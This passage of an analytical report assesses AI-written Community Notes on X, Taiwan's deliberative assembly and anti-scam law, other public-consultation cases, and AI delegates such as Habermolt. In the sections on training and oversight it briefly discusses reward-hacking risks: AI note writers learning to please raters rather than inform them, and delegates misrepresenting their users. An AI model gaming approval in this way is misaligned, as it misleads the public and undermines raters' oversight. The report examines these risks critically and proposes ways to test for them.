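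Public code and ratings help outsiders detect interference with individual verdicts, but X alone sets the rules, including the threshold for displaying a note and the penalties in the formula. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that these choices determine how much polarizing content goes without a note. X also decided unilaterally to admit AI note writers, and Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to a report that eight of them now write half of all notes. The company could stop publishing its data or close the programme at any time, just as Meta unilaterally announced the end of its US fact-checking programme in January 2025.

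Elon Musk, who controls X, complained in February 2025 that Community Notes were "being gamed", as Indicator (2025) reported. If he believes this, he has a reason to change the rules, and he has a personal interest in the result because many notes are proposed on his own posts. By March 2025, contributors had proposed over 19,000 notes on more than 3,300 of his posts, and only about 3 percent of those posts had gained a displayed note. Deadlock between opposing raters, rather than favoritism, could explain this low rate and the even lower rate for Kamala Harris's campaign account, which was below 0.1 percent. Researchers can investigate further by rerunning X's published code on the published ratings. Outsiders cannot do the same for notes on Mark Zuckerberg's posts until Meta publishes comparable data.

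## Field data on AI note writers: does the system grow with AI capability?

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write Community Notes but not rate them. This is the most direct test so far of the claim that coordination tools improve as AI improves, because AI takes over writing while volunteers still do the rating. If writing was the main obstacle to displaying more notes, the number displayed should keep growing as AI writers get better and more numerous, but if the obstacle is the supply of ratings, growth should slow once AI-written notes take up all the ratings volunteers can provide.

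### The proposal: AI writes, people rate

Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed this division of labor in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They argued that people trust a note because of who approved it, not who drafted it, so AI could do much of the drafting as long as only people rated the notes. Three of the nine co-authors worked on Community Notes at X.

The proposal also describes how to train the writers through reinforcement learning from community feedback. A model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a draft, calculate the draft's expected note intercept from those predictions, and reward the AI writer for a high intercept.

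Li and colleagues saw several risks. An AI writer trained to win approval might learn to write persuasive but wrong notes, which they call "helpfulness hacking". Volunteers might lose interest once AI wrote most of the notes. AI notes might converge on a bland, inoffensive style. AI could also write far more notes than people have time to rate.

### How an AI account earns the right to write

When X announced the scheme in July 2025, it promised to label AI notes and hold them to the same standard as human ones, according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* (2025). *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), describes the system most fully. All six co-authors work on Community Notes for SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok.

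A new AI account must first pass an automatic test on its 50 most recent practice notes. At least 95 percent must have working links, and at least 98 percent must pass a filter for abuse. Another model scores whether each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion, and at least 30 percent of the notes must beat the weakest fifth of displayed notes. Of the 65 accounts that began the test, five failed the opinion check, and 28 either never finished or passed and then published nothing. The other 32 accounts published notes, and 19 of those accounts are still active.

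X's daily quota restricts AI writers much more than the test does. It depends on a hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated "Helpful" − notes rated "Not Helpful") ÷ all notes counted

The main version covers the last 14 days and leaves out notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings. An account may write 15 notes a day at a hit rate of 5 percent, 50 at 10 percent, and the maximum of 500 at 20 percent. Raising the hit rate from 10 to 20 percent therefore increases the expected net gain from 5 helpful notes a day to 100. Among human notes with enough ratings to count, 10.4 percent are rated "Helpful" and 9.0 percent "Not Helpful". An AI account with that record would have a hit rate of 1.4 percent and could write only five notes a day.

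X supplies posts to the AI writers in four feeds. The smallest has about 428 posts a day, each with note requests from several users. The largest has about 24,400 a day and includes posts based on weaker signals, such as someone asking Grok whether a post is true. The median post is about three hours old when it appears in the largest feed, compared with ten hours in the smallest. But a far smaller share of the posts in the largest feed will ever get a displayed note, so X opens the larger feeds only to accounts with good records.

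### X's own Community Writer

X also runs an AI note writer of its own, the Community Writer, through the same interface. It works in five steps:

1. A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note. It drops most of the others from the largest feed.
2. Two versions of Grok research each remaining post and write up to three drafts each, or decline to write one. X gave one version extra training on what people had found helpful in past notes.
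3. Further models reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve, that repeat recent mistakes, or whose sources don't match the picture or video in the post.
4. The software submits the best surviving note and checks its ratings every minute. If they suggest that the note will fail, the software deletes it, sometimes after only three ratings.
5. If the note still has no verdict after one hour or three hours, the system may submit a substantially different version.

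The largest feed contained 682,889 posts between June 2 and 29, 2026, and the first model kept 116,649 of them. The writers drafted notes for 76,787 posts and submitted notes on 8,981, of which 946 had a note displayed. Deleting weak notes early saves volunteers the time they would spend rating them. The deleted notes still count against the quota, so the Community Writer cannot submit everything and delete the failures.

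### How much the system has grown

Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes gaining helpful status each day rose by 86.0 percent between September 2025 and September 2026. They compared a four-week average from before the first AI writer with one from a year later, so changes in the news, the rules or the number of raters may have contributed. AI probably accounts for most of the rise, since the Community Writer alone produced 52 percent of displayed notes in June 2026, though it used only 22 percent of the ratings.

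Judging by the figures from Miller and colleagues, AI writing seems to have partly replaced human writing, although they describe it as an addition. For every 100 notes displayed before AI writers arrived, X displayed 186 a year later. If the Community Writer's share was still 52 percent, it wrote about 97 of those, and everyone else wrote about 89. Some of those 89 came from other AI writers, so the number from human volunteers would have fallen by more than a tenth. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from June and September.

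AI may not have caused the whole decline. Indicator found that the number of people who wrote at least one note a month was already down by 8.4 percent in 2025. But volunteers may also have left AI to correct posts they would once have corrected themselves.

Among posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 42 percent had only AI notes and 30 percent had only human ones. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42 percent as cases where volunteers saw the AI note and did not feel the need to write another. But perhaps no volunteer had noticed the post, or one would have written a note a few hours later without the AI note. X could test this by keeping AI writers away from a random sample of posts and counting how many got a human note. AI writers still miss a good deal, since 30 percent of the posts had only human notes.

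AI has also made the first step, proposing a note, faster. When the Community Writer and somebody else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60 percent of the time. Rating then takes several hours no matter who wrote the note, so it now makes up a larger part of the delay.

### Whether AI notes are better than human ones

Three other studies compare AI notes with human ones, and their results appear to conflict. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the free-market think tank R Street, covers all notes from the first seven months. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, by Li and Bakker of MIT, compares notes from an AI writer they built with human notes on the same posts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, by De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), also includes notes that Grok drafted and people helped revise. None of these researchers worked for X, although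 Li, Bakker and De had written the 2025 proposal with X employees.

| Study | Period | Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Street | September 2025 to March 2026 | All AI and human notes, on any post | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* | November 2025 to January 2026 | One AI writer's notes and human notes on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
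| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | All AI and human notes, plus collaborative notes | 14.1% | 9.0% |

R Street's comparison favors AI for reasons unrelated to writing quality. AI writers can only propose corrections, whereas 17.6 percent of the human notes argued that a post was not misleading, and X never displays such notes. Without them, the human success rate would be about 11 percent. AI writers also work from lists of posts that users have already questioned. On the posts that Li and Bakker's system chose, human notes succeeded 18.0 percent of the time, twice the human average in R Street's data. Much of the AI advantage may therefore come from working on posts where notes tend to succeed.

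Li and Bakker's raw result has the opposite problem, because the AI notes were at a disadvantage. When a post had both kinds of note, the human one came first about two-thirds of the time, so it had longer to collect ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22. The formula's penalties hold down the scores of notes with few ratings.

To avoid this problem, they examined 108,169 individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, raters near the political center scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human ones. The difference was similar among left-leaning raters but only about one point among right-leaning raters. People who had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave the two the same rating 71.0 percent of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8 percent of the time and preferred the human one 13.2 percent of the time. AI notes seem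 to be somewhat better on average, but the advantage is much smaller than R Street's figures suggest.

Raters liked the AI notes' sources and neutral language. Their most common complaint, which R Street found in 50.6 percent of "Not Helpful" ratings of AI notes, was that the note was not needed. For example, one AI note correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. At a minute and a half per rating, volunteers spent about 6,900 hours over seven months reading AI notes they considered unnecessary.

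Li and Bakker found that their AI note writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. It did not have specialized detection tools, so other systems may do better. Still, the weakness is serious if better AI also brings more fakes.

So far the data show that Community Notes grows when X uses more AI, but none of these studies isolates the effect of a more capable model. R Street found that AI writers' monthly output rose from 93 notes in September 2025 to 8,109 in February 2026, while the share of notes displayed stayed between 17.5 and 20.2 percent from October on. The models may have improved during those months while the writers moved on to harder posts, which would hide the improvement. To measure the effect of a better model, researchers would have to run an old model and a new one on the same randomly chosen posts.

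### Notes that AI and people write together

X introduced collaborative notes in February 2026. An experienced volunteer flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and volunteers rate it and suggest changes. Grok then decides whether to write a new version. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 note versions that X had published by May 5, which covered 10,600 posts.

People's suggestions affected the notes. Grok adopted 37.7 percent of the suggestions that criticized a source, but only 1.2 percent of those that expressed a value judgment. Later versions scored higher than first drafts, especially after many revisions. Some of this improvement may be regression to the mean, because X revises a note more readily when it scores badly, and a note that scored low by chance will tend to score higher next time even if the revision makes no difference.

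Only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes gained helpful status. At most about 3.3 percent of the posts got a displayed note this way, assuming every successful version was on a different post. The main reason seems to be too few raters. A note generally needs about ten ratings to gain helpful status, but the median collaborative note had only five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. Each new version also starts with no ratings, and only 40.9 percent of the people who rated a first version rated the second.

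De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next. They also point out that 76.5 percent of the posts had no other note, so collaborative notes may reach posts that are harder to correct or that fewer people see. Even so, the result is discouraging for the idea that people and AI should work closely together on every note. The collaborative system also has the fewest volunteers, though it requires the most work from them.

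### How far a fixed supply of ratings can go

R Street divided the total number of ratings on each kind of note by the number of notes that gained helpful status. The result was 304 ratings for each successful AI note and 908 for each successful human one. At those rates, a million ratings would yield:

1,000,000 ÷ 304 ≈ 3,290 displayed AI notes

1,000,000 ÷ 908 ≈ 1,100 displayed human notes

Switching from all human-written notes to all AI-written notes could roughly triple the number of displayed notes. After that, more AI notes would only spread the same ratings across more drafts.

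The June 2026 figures point to a similar limit. The Community Writer produced 52 percent of displayed notes with 22 percent of the ratings. If the other ratings had been as productive, X would have displayed about 2.4 times as many notes (52 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 236 for every 100 it did display).

Even these limits may be too high. Human writers take on many posts that AI writers avoid, and AI would probably need more ratings per success on those posts. The figure of 908 also includes ratings of human notes that defended a post and could never appear. AI has a smaller advantage over the best volunteers. In June, 29 percent of the ratings on the Community Writer's notes went to notes that gained helpful status, compared with 17 percent for the volunteers X classes as top writers.

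However, a note can succeed with fewer than 304 ratings. That average is high because notes on popular posts attract hundreds of ratings, many more than they need, while 54 percent of undecided notes have fewer than ten. The same volunteers could get more notes displayed if X directed them to promising notes that lack ratings. R Street estimates that full reviews of 7,040 neglected AI notes would have produced 6,193 more displayed notes, nearly doubling the AI total. The estimate assumes that almost all of the neglected notes would reach a verdict and succeed as often as earlier notes that reached one. That is too optimistic, since many notes with plenty of ratings never get a verdict.

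Li and colleagues suggest reusing approved notes. If volunteers approve a note on a fake video and 20 other posts contain the same video, software could attach the note to all of them without more ratings. But it could also attach the note to a post that shares the video to make fun of it. They also suggest having two AI systems argue for and against a note, so that raters can find its weak points faster.

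R Street goes further and proposes AI raters trained to represent different political viewpoints. Their ratings would count for less than people's. This could remove the limit almost entirely. But AI would then both write the notes and help decide which ones the public sees. As the system relied more on AI ratings to grow, its verdicts would be weaker evidence that opposing groups of people agree.

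### Whether people still decide

For now, only people can rate notes, and an AI writer cannot override their ratings. But AI increasingly determines which notes they get to rate. In June 2026, the Community Writer submitted notes on only 12 percent of the posts in the largest feed that it had drafted notes for. Many of the other drafts were probably poor, but its models mostly predict whether raters will approve of a note. If the models predict that one political side will reject an accurate correction, the Community Writer may discard it. X's public data includes volunteers' unsuccessful notes, which researchers can examine, but not the drafts that the Community Writer never submits.

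X trained one of the Community Writer's models on notes that people had found helpful. This creates a related risk, because a writer rewarded for approval may learn to please raters instead of informing them. Skeptical raters who check sources offer some protection, but Li and colleagues warn that more advanced models could assemble solid-looking evidence for almost any claim, which would make errors harder to find.

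There is no evidence yet that this has happened, but the field studies could easily have missed it because they measure approval rather than accuracy. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer cited more credible sources than human writers did, but a note can still misrepresent a credible source. A better test would have independent fact-checkers grade a random sample of displayed notes without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. If yearly tests showed accuracy falling while approval rose, that would be strong evidence that the writers were learning to win approval at the expense of accuracy.

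### Who runs the AI writers

A few accounts write most of the AI notes. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported in November that an account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had published more than twice as many notes since September 1 as any other contributor. Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts, including that one, wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of the notes the public saw, according to Indicator.

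Indicator described the people behind the bots as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. R Street said the operators were unknown, but also that the most productive were small-scale and often individuals. It used this to argue against state AI laws that small developers would struggle to follow. Later evidence contradicts both descriptions. Miller and colleagues showed that X's own writer produced more than half of all displayed notes in June. In October 2026, DiResta, who had built an AI note writer to check claims about the midterm elections, reported that X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes.

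These reports are consistent because the Community Writer uses several accounts. In June it submitted notes on about 1,400 posts a day, although a single account may write no more than 500 notes. Outsiders can also use several accounts, as Li and Bakker did, but few have X's resources.

X's defense is that people still choose the notes. Keith Coleman told Indicator that the growing number of displayed notes shows that "people clearly value notes from AI writers". Miller and colleagues add that the Community Writer has no private access to X's systems, is subject to the same test and quotas as any other AI writer, and runs on code that anyone can inspect or reuse. These safeguards are real, and outsiders can also use X's public data to check whether X scores its own writer's notes more generously than other people's.

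The safeguards work less well against bias in what the Community Writer leaves out, because raters can only judge notes that someone has written. If the Community Writer wrote no notes on false posts by one party's politicians, all the notes it published could still be fair. Volunteers could fill the gap if enough of them stayed active. X's dominance in note writing also makes the system fragile, since X would lose about half of its displayed notes if it switched the Community Writer off.

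### Subjects on which people disagree

AI writers may help with political disputes, where the bridging rule leaves many accurate notes hidden. R Street found that 15.8 percent of AI notes on politics gained helpful status, compared with 5.7 percent of human notes. On war and conflict, the figures were 13.2 and 7.1 percent. The two groups did not write about the same posts, but the neutral language that raters noticed in AI notes could plausibly win over some opponents.

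In the dispute over Spencer Pratt's votes in Los Angeles, DiResta notes that both people and AI had written corrections that X never displayed. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, examined posts that made false claims about the midterm elections that November, including at least four by Elon Musk. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 93.1 percent of the false claims had no displayed note two weeks before the vote, although AI had been writing notes for more than a year.

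X's quota discourages AI writers from writing about such subjects. Suppose an AI writer has a hit rate of 20 percent on ordinary posts and 5 percent on political ones. If it writes only about ordinary posts, it can submit 500 notes a day, for an expected net gain of 100 helpful notes. If it splits its notes equally between the two, its hit rate falls to 12.5 percent and its limit to 125 notes, for an expected net gain of about 16, of which only 3 are political. If it writes only about political posts, it can submit 15 notes a day, for an expected net gain of less than one.

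X could reduce this penalty by comparing each AI writer's record with the average for the same subject. Developers would then have a reason to build AI writers that specialize in elections or wars. But these writers would use more ratings for each displayed note, so X would have to accept fewer corrections overall to get more on the most divisive subjects.

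## Case reports from governments and civic groups

X automatically displays a note once it wins enough support from opposing groups. By contrast, citizens who agree on a policy usually have to wait for a minister, a legislature or a company to act, and any of these can decline.

Case reports can show what officials did with the results of a public consultation, but not what they would have done without them. Governments often consult the public on subjects where they already plan to act, so a law passed a few months later is weak evidence that the consultation had any effect. Organizers also write many of the reports themselves and have reason to publicize their successes. The best check is to compare their account with documents from before the process and with evidence from outsiders. Taiwan's 2024 assembly on AI and online deception can be checked fairly thoroughly this way.

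### Taiwan's assembly

In the second half of 2023, Taiwanese police asked social media companies to remove about 50,000 fraudulent advertisements, more than 90 percent of them on Facebook, according to Taipei Times (2024). Many used fake images of business leaders and celebrities to promote investments. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, which Audrey Tang then led, texted 200,000 random phone numbers to invite people to an online assembly. The assembly took place on the afternoon of March 23, 2024, with 447 people discussing AI in groups of about ten.

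In *Communal AI for a Plural World*, Tang describes what the groups proposed. One wanted to label every social media advertisement "probably scam" until somebody digitally signed for it. Another wanted Facebook to repay in full anyone who lost money to an unsigned advertisement. A third suggested slowing down the video servers of any foreign company that ignored the rules. Language models then combined the groups' ideas, experts answered questions about their feasibility, and more than 85 percent of the participants supported the resulting package. Tang writes that the AI "only facilitates", because people had to persuade the others at their table before an idea could go further.

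The Ministry of Digital Affairs' official record, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, describes a broader event. The organizers had set four questions in advance, mostly about how large platforms should use AI to protect information integrity. Software managed the speaking turns, encouraged quiet participants and transcribed the discussion. The record does not mention the repayment of losses or the slower connections. Both ideas may well have come up in one of the 44 groups, but the published survey results do not include them.

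Those results also raise doubts about how much agreement the assembly created. The share of participants who supported heavy fines for platforms that damage the integrity of information by misusing AI fell from 89.9 percent before the discussions to 85.5 percent after. Support for most other measures also started high and fell slightly. The largest drop was in support for making platforms disclose their algorithms, from 83.1 to 55.6 percent. Participants evidently reconsidered that idea, but on fines the assembly mostly confirmed what they already thought.

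The survey also did not settle its first question, whether platforms or the government should take the lead. Afterward, 85.3 percent agreed that platforms should bear the primary responsibility, and 86.2 percent agreed that the government should. At least 71 percent must have agreed with both, so a minister could have cited the result to justify either policy.

The ministry matched the participants to the population by age, gender and region, but about 88 percent had a college or graduate degree, and 93 percent used a computer or the internet at work, compared with 54 percent of Taiwan's workers. These figures conflict with Tang's statement in AI Frontiers that the participants mirrored the population by age, education, region and occupation. Only 1,760 of the 200,000 text messages, or 0.9 percent, led to a valid response. The assembly heard little from people with less education, who may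 be more exposed to scams or may object more to identity checks.

### From the assembly to the law

The dates fit Tang's account that the assembly led to legislation. About seven weeks after the assembly, the cabinet approved anti-fraud bills that would require large platforms to verify and publish the identity of their advertisers, appoint a legal representative in Taiwan and remove fraudulent content (ECCT, *Cabinet proposes stricter anti-fraud measures*, 2024). The legislature passed the main act on July 12 (Chung, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*, 2024). The enforcement rules allow fines of up to NT$25 million (about US$780,000) for a platform that leaves a fraudulent advertisement up for more than 24 hours after the government reports it (Shan, *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules*, 2024).

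But some of the main ideas were older than the assembly. A Reuters investigation, reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), describes a 2023 law that required platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Lawrence Lessig, Ching-Yi Liu and Isabel Hou*, a transcript from the same year, Tang says that a law already in effect made Meta, which owns Facebook, liable for a victim's whole loss if it ignored a warning about a fake. Tang later credited a very similar proposal to one of the groups. The 2024 rules extended verification to all advertisers, which Reuters attributes to regulators' frustration with Meta's slow response to the earlier law.

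The assembly's result was not binding. The Ministry of Digital Affairs said at the time, in *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*, that the participants' views would provide "important references" for policy. Tang says the bill passed easily because any legislator who opposed it would have looked "pro-fraud". Legislators would have faced that pressure even without an assembly, since fraud is unpopular with voters.

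The assembly may still have helped. Platforms often object that rules on content threaten free speech, and the ministry could answer that citizens had discussed the issue and still wanted fines and labels. The ministry also linked their views to a provision of the bill that requires advertisers to disclose deepfakes. The evidence is consistent with the claim that the assembly strengthened or sped up a law the government was already preparing, but it does not support the claim that 447 citizens designed the law.

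### Whether the advertisements were gone by 2025

Tang has made this claim several times. Tang said in AI Frontiers that the scam advertisements "were gone" by 2025, in the talk that there were "virtually no" fake advertisements that year, and in an interview in *Democratization* (Tang, 2026) that there were "just no deepfake ads anymore". The government's own figures contradict all three statements.

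Since December 2023, the ministry has scanned advertising platforms for two kinds of likely fraud. The following numbers come from Ministry of Digital Affairs' *114年度施政績效報告*, its performance report for 2025, and Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026):

| Suspected scam advertisements found | Highest week of 2024 | Average week, December 2025 | Average week, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
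| Financial and investment | 77,484 | 1,749 | 388 |
| Impersonation | 38,139 | 2,278 | 670 |

At the end of 2025, the scans were still finding about 4,000 suspected scams a week, but the decline was very large. Comparing the worst week of 2024 with an average week in 2025 exaggerates the decline. But even if a typical week in 2024 had only a quarter as many investment scams as the worst week, the number still fell by about 91 percent by December 2025.

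Other counts went up. The financial regulator's reports of scam advertisements on Meta and Google rose 7.1 percent in the first five months of 2025 from a year earlier, according to 陳 (2025). The ministry also runs a website where people can report suspected fraud, including messages and advertisements. Officials and impersonated celebrities confirmed 260,444 of these reports in the site's first 15 months, to the end of 2025, and another 281,638 in the first six and a half months of 2026. More people may have learned about the website, and a scan can miss scams that have changed their appearance. These figures cannot show that fraud is rising, but they make it unlikely that fraud has disappeared.

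In the summer of 2025, Taipei's city government reported 1,763 advertisements to the ministry. Meta had not removed 77 of them in time, and the other 1,686 lacked proper information about the advertiser. The ministry fined Meta NT$2.5 million, according to TVBS. Scammers also reach people by means other than advertisements. In a survey by the anti-scam organization GASA (2026), 41 percent of respondents in Taiwan said they had encountered scams on social media, and 23 percent said they had encountered them in digital advertisements.

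Independent reporting supports the more modest claim that verification reduces scam advertisements. Taipei Times (2025) reported that a journalist who tried to place experimental scam advertisements on Meta's platforms in 2025 could not place them in Taiwan or Singapore because both require verification. Meta's internal tests, obtained by Reuters, showed that verification immediately reduced scam advertisements in such countries by up to 29 percent. That is far less than the decline in the ministry's scans, so other measures probably contributed, including the scans themselves, the reporting website and faster removal.

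The same documents show that Meta complied because of the threat of fines, whatever the assembly contributed. Regulators had told the company that it would owe $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement, and its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan. Verification worldwide would have cost about $2 billion, and Meta chose to adopt it only where the law required it.

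Taiwan's success also led to more scams for people in other countries, who had no part in the assembly. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the advertisement more often elsewhere, and Meta recovered much of the revenue. Staff warned that the harm would move across borders unless governments enforced verification globally.

### vTaiwan and the dispute over Uber

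Taiwan's best-known earlier experiment was vTaiwan, built by volunteers in the civic technology group g0v. A government minister had asked the group for a way to discuss new laws with the public after protesters occupied parliament in 2014. In 2015, the group used vTaiwan for a dispute over UberX, a service whose drivers did not have professional licenses. Taxi drivers wanted the government to enforce the law, but many passengers preferred Uber.

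Anyone could join online. Participants wrote short statements in Polis and voted on each other's. Polis grouped the participants by their votes, without using a language model. Supporters and opponents of Uber soon formed separate groups. As people kept submitting statements that might win over the other side, both groups came to support fair rules on insurance and taxes, along with pressure on ordinary taxis to match Uber's quality. Officials, taxi associations and Uber then discussed these points at a public meeting that vTaiwan streamed live.

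In 2016, the government adopted rules for a new kind of taxi that customers could book through an app and that did not have to be yellow. The rules followed several points from the consultation, which the government had agreed beforehand to discuss, so there is fairly good evidence that the consultation influenced them. The agreement did not settle the conflict with Uber, which had taken part in the discussion without committing to accept the result. The company suspended its service in early 2017 after the government raised its fines, returned two months later with licensed rental cars, and faced new restrictions on those cars in 2019.

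By 2018, vTaiwan's organizers counted 26 issues they had handled, about 80 percent of which had led to some government action. Use then declined. Ministries had no duty to bring a dispute to vTaiwan or to act on its conclusions, and Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped create it, called it "a tiger without teeth". People have less reason to take part in a consultation if officials may ignore it. Volunteers also had to do much of the work, while the government developed its own channels for petitions and public meetings. Tang told Lessig that OpenAI later funded vTaiwan as one of ten teams working on public input to AI, but a research grant does not commit ministries to respond.

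Tang credits more than 100 collaborative meetings with raising trust in Taiwan's presidency from 9 percent in 2014 to over 70 percent in 2020. The meetings may have helped, but the change of president in 2016 or Taiwan's unusual success at containing COVID-19 in 2020 could easily have mattered more.

### A county plan in Kentucky

Warren County, which includes the city of Bowling Green, used AI for a lower-stakes purpose, to learn what residents wanted the area to be like in 25 years. For about a month in early 2025, nearly 8,000 people submitted roughly 4,000 ideas through Polis and cast more than a million votes on them. Sensemaker, a set of language-model tools from Google's Jigsaw unit, sorted the ideas by subject and summarized where people agreed. One popular idea was to attract more medical specialists so that patients would not have to travel to Nashville.

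This is a good use of AI because a small county staff could not easily read a million votes and thousands of comments, and residents could see that many of their neighbors shared their priorities. But participants volunteered, so they may have differed from the people who stayed away. Also, 2,370 ideas, about 60 percent of the total, had at least 80 percent support. A list that long does little to help planners decide what to pay for first. Residents could approve of new clinics, parks and restaurants without choosing among them or accepting a higher tax.

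The county's leaders sent the results to volunteers working on a long-term plan. The leaders had not promised to carry out the most popular ideas, and an official who later builds a clinic might have done so without the consultation. To find out whether the consultation mattered, researchers would need to compare the county's priorities and budgets before and after it.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

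In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (2025), Konya, Thorburn and colleagues describe a project with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organizations. The project ran from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. More than 100 peacebuilders took part, including Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza.

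The participants answered questions online and judged each other's answers. Language models helped turn the answers into draft statements, and a bridging method searched for drafts with support on both sides. The participants then approved a set of joint statements, including demands to world leaders, with at least 84 percent agreement on each side.

It is impressive that the peacebuilders reached agreement while their communities were at war. The AI let them do it remotely, and many of them could not have met in person. But all of them already worked for peace, so their agreement is little evidence that most Israelis or Palestinians would accept the same text, let alone the leaders who command the fighting. None of those leaders had agreed to respond to the demands, and there is no sign that the statements changed a military or diplomatic decision. The project gave the peacebuilders a common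 position to campaign for, which may be valuable if negotiators ever want one.

### Public rules for an AI model

The public can also help decide how AI itself should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants contributed 1,127 statements to Polis and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers removed duplicates, turned the widely supported statements into a constitution, and trained a model to follow it.

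About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in tests than a comparable model trained on Anthropic's version, and did about equally well on language and mathematics.

This experiment went further than most consultations because the researchers built what people had asked for and tested it. They still made many choices, including which statements to leave out, how much agreement to require and how to reword opinions as instructions. All the participants were American, though people around the world use such models. Anthropic had not promised to release the public's model and did not replace its own constitution with the public one. But in 2024 it added a disability rights principle from this work to the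 constitution for its Claude 3 models.

Tang, who supports such projects, told Lessig that AI companies use them partly as customer surveys and partly for "an air of democratic legitimacy", and that this may be something of an abuse of the term. Consulting the public does not give people a share of control if the company can choose which of their rules to adopt.

### Whether agreement changed a decision

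| Case | Did the result bind anyone? | Did agreement change a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's 2024 assembly | No, although the later law bound platforms | Possibly the speed or details of a law already in preparation |
| vTaiwan on Uber | No, but the government had agreed to discuss it | Probably, for the new taxi rules |
| Warren County | No | Not shown |
| Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders | No | No sign that it did |
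| Anthropic's public constitution | No | Yes, for one principle |

None of these results was binding. The two clearest effects came when a government or company had asked for the public's view and could adopt part of it without giving up much. When powerful people had much to lose, as in the war, agreement among the participants gave them no reason to yield. The cases are some evidence that the tools help people find agreement, but very little evidence that they can restrain someone who wants to dominate.

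An advisory result can still be useful, because it may show a politician that a compromise is safer than it looked, and it leaves elected officials responsible for the decision. Making every result binding would also be risky when participants are self-selected or when whoever runs the software can influence the summary. A council could take a middle course by promising to vote on any proposal that wins enough support in every group and to explain each rejection publicly. If it also published its plans before the consultation, outsiders could see which of them changed.

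## Prototypes in which AI agents deliberate or bargain for people

AI mediators still take up participants' time, so someone with an hour a month for public affairs might manage one mediated discussion, but not forty. AI delegates would take part on the person's behalf. Human attention could then stop limiting the scale of deliberation, but delegates are also the coordination tool most likely to replace the people they serve.

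### Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website on which AI delegates discuss political, social and ethical questions for their users. It works like this:

1. The delegate chats with its user and saves what it learns about their values in a text file, its memory, which it draws on in every discussion.
2. At intervals that the user chooses, the delegate looks through the open questions and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. The user may not know that it has joined.
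3. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences in the user's name.
4. It reads the other delegates' opinions and may propose a statement for the whole group.
5. It ranks all the proposed statements, and a voting rule compares them two at a time, as in the Habermas Machine, to find a winner.

A discussion can stay open indefinitely. When a delegate adds a statement, the software puts it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their delegates move it up or down. Users can change the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement their delegate wrote, and the software then recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows each user the recent action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. Users can also send their delegate to a particular question, and it first interviews them about that subject.

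By May 2026, the site's 159 delegates had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. *Habermolt* reports that the opinions were often suspiciously similar. On a scale where texts with the same meaning score close to 1, opinions written from memory alone had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the subject. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Delegates with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people willing to be interviewed may have more unusual views. Still, the most likely explanation is that when a delegate lacks information about its user's views, it writes what the model would have produced anyway.

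*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes agents that researchers built from the records of participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll. The agents failed to match the participants' opinions in the first survey, and they gave too little weight to arguments attributed to their peers. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents with assigned political positions drifted toward the model's own views as they debated.

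Shared errors of this kind do not cancel out in a large group. Suppose each of *n* delegates misjudges its user's position by a typical amount *s*, and the errors have a correlation of *r*. Then:

mean squared error of the group's average = *s*² × (1 ÷ *n* + (1 − 1 ÷ *n*) × *r*)

With 1,000 delegates and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about 0.101 × *s*², about the same as for ten delegates with independent errors. Adding another million delegates with the same correlation would hardly reduce it.

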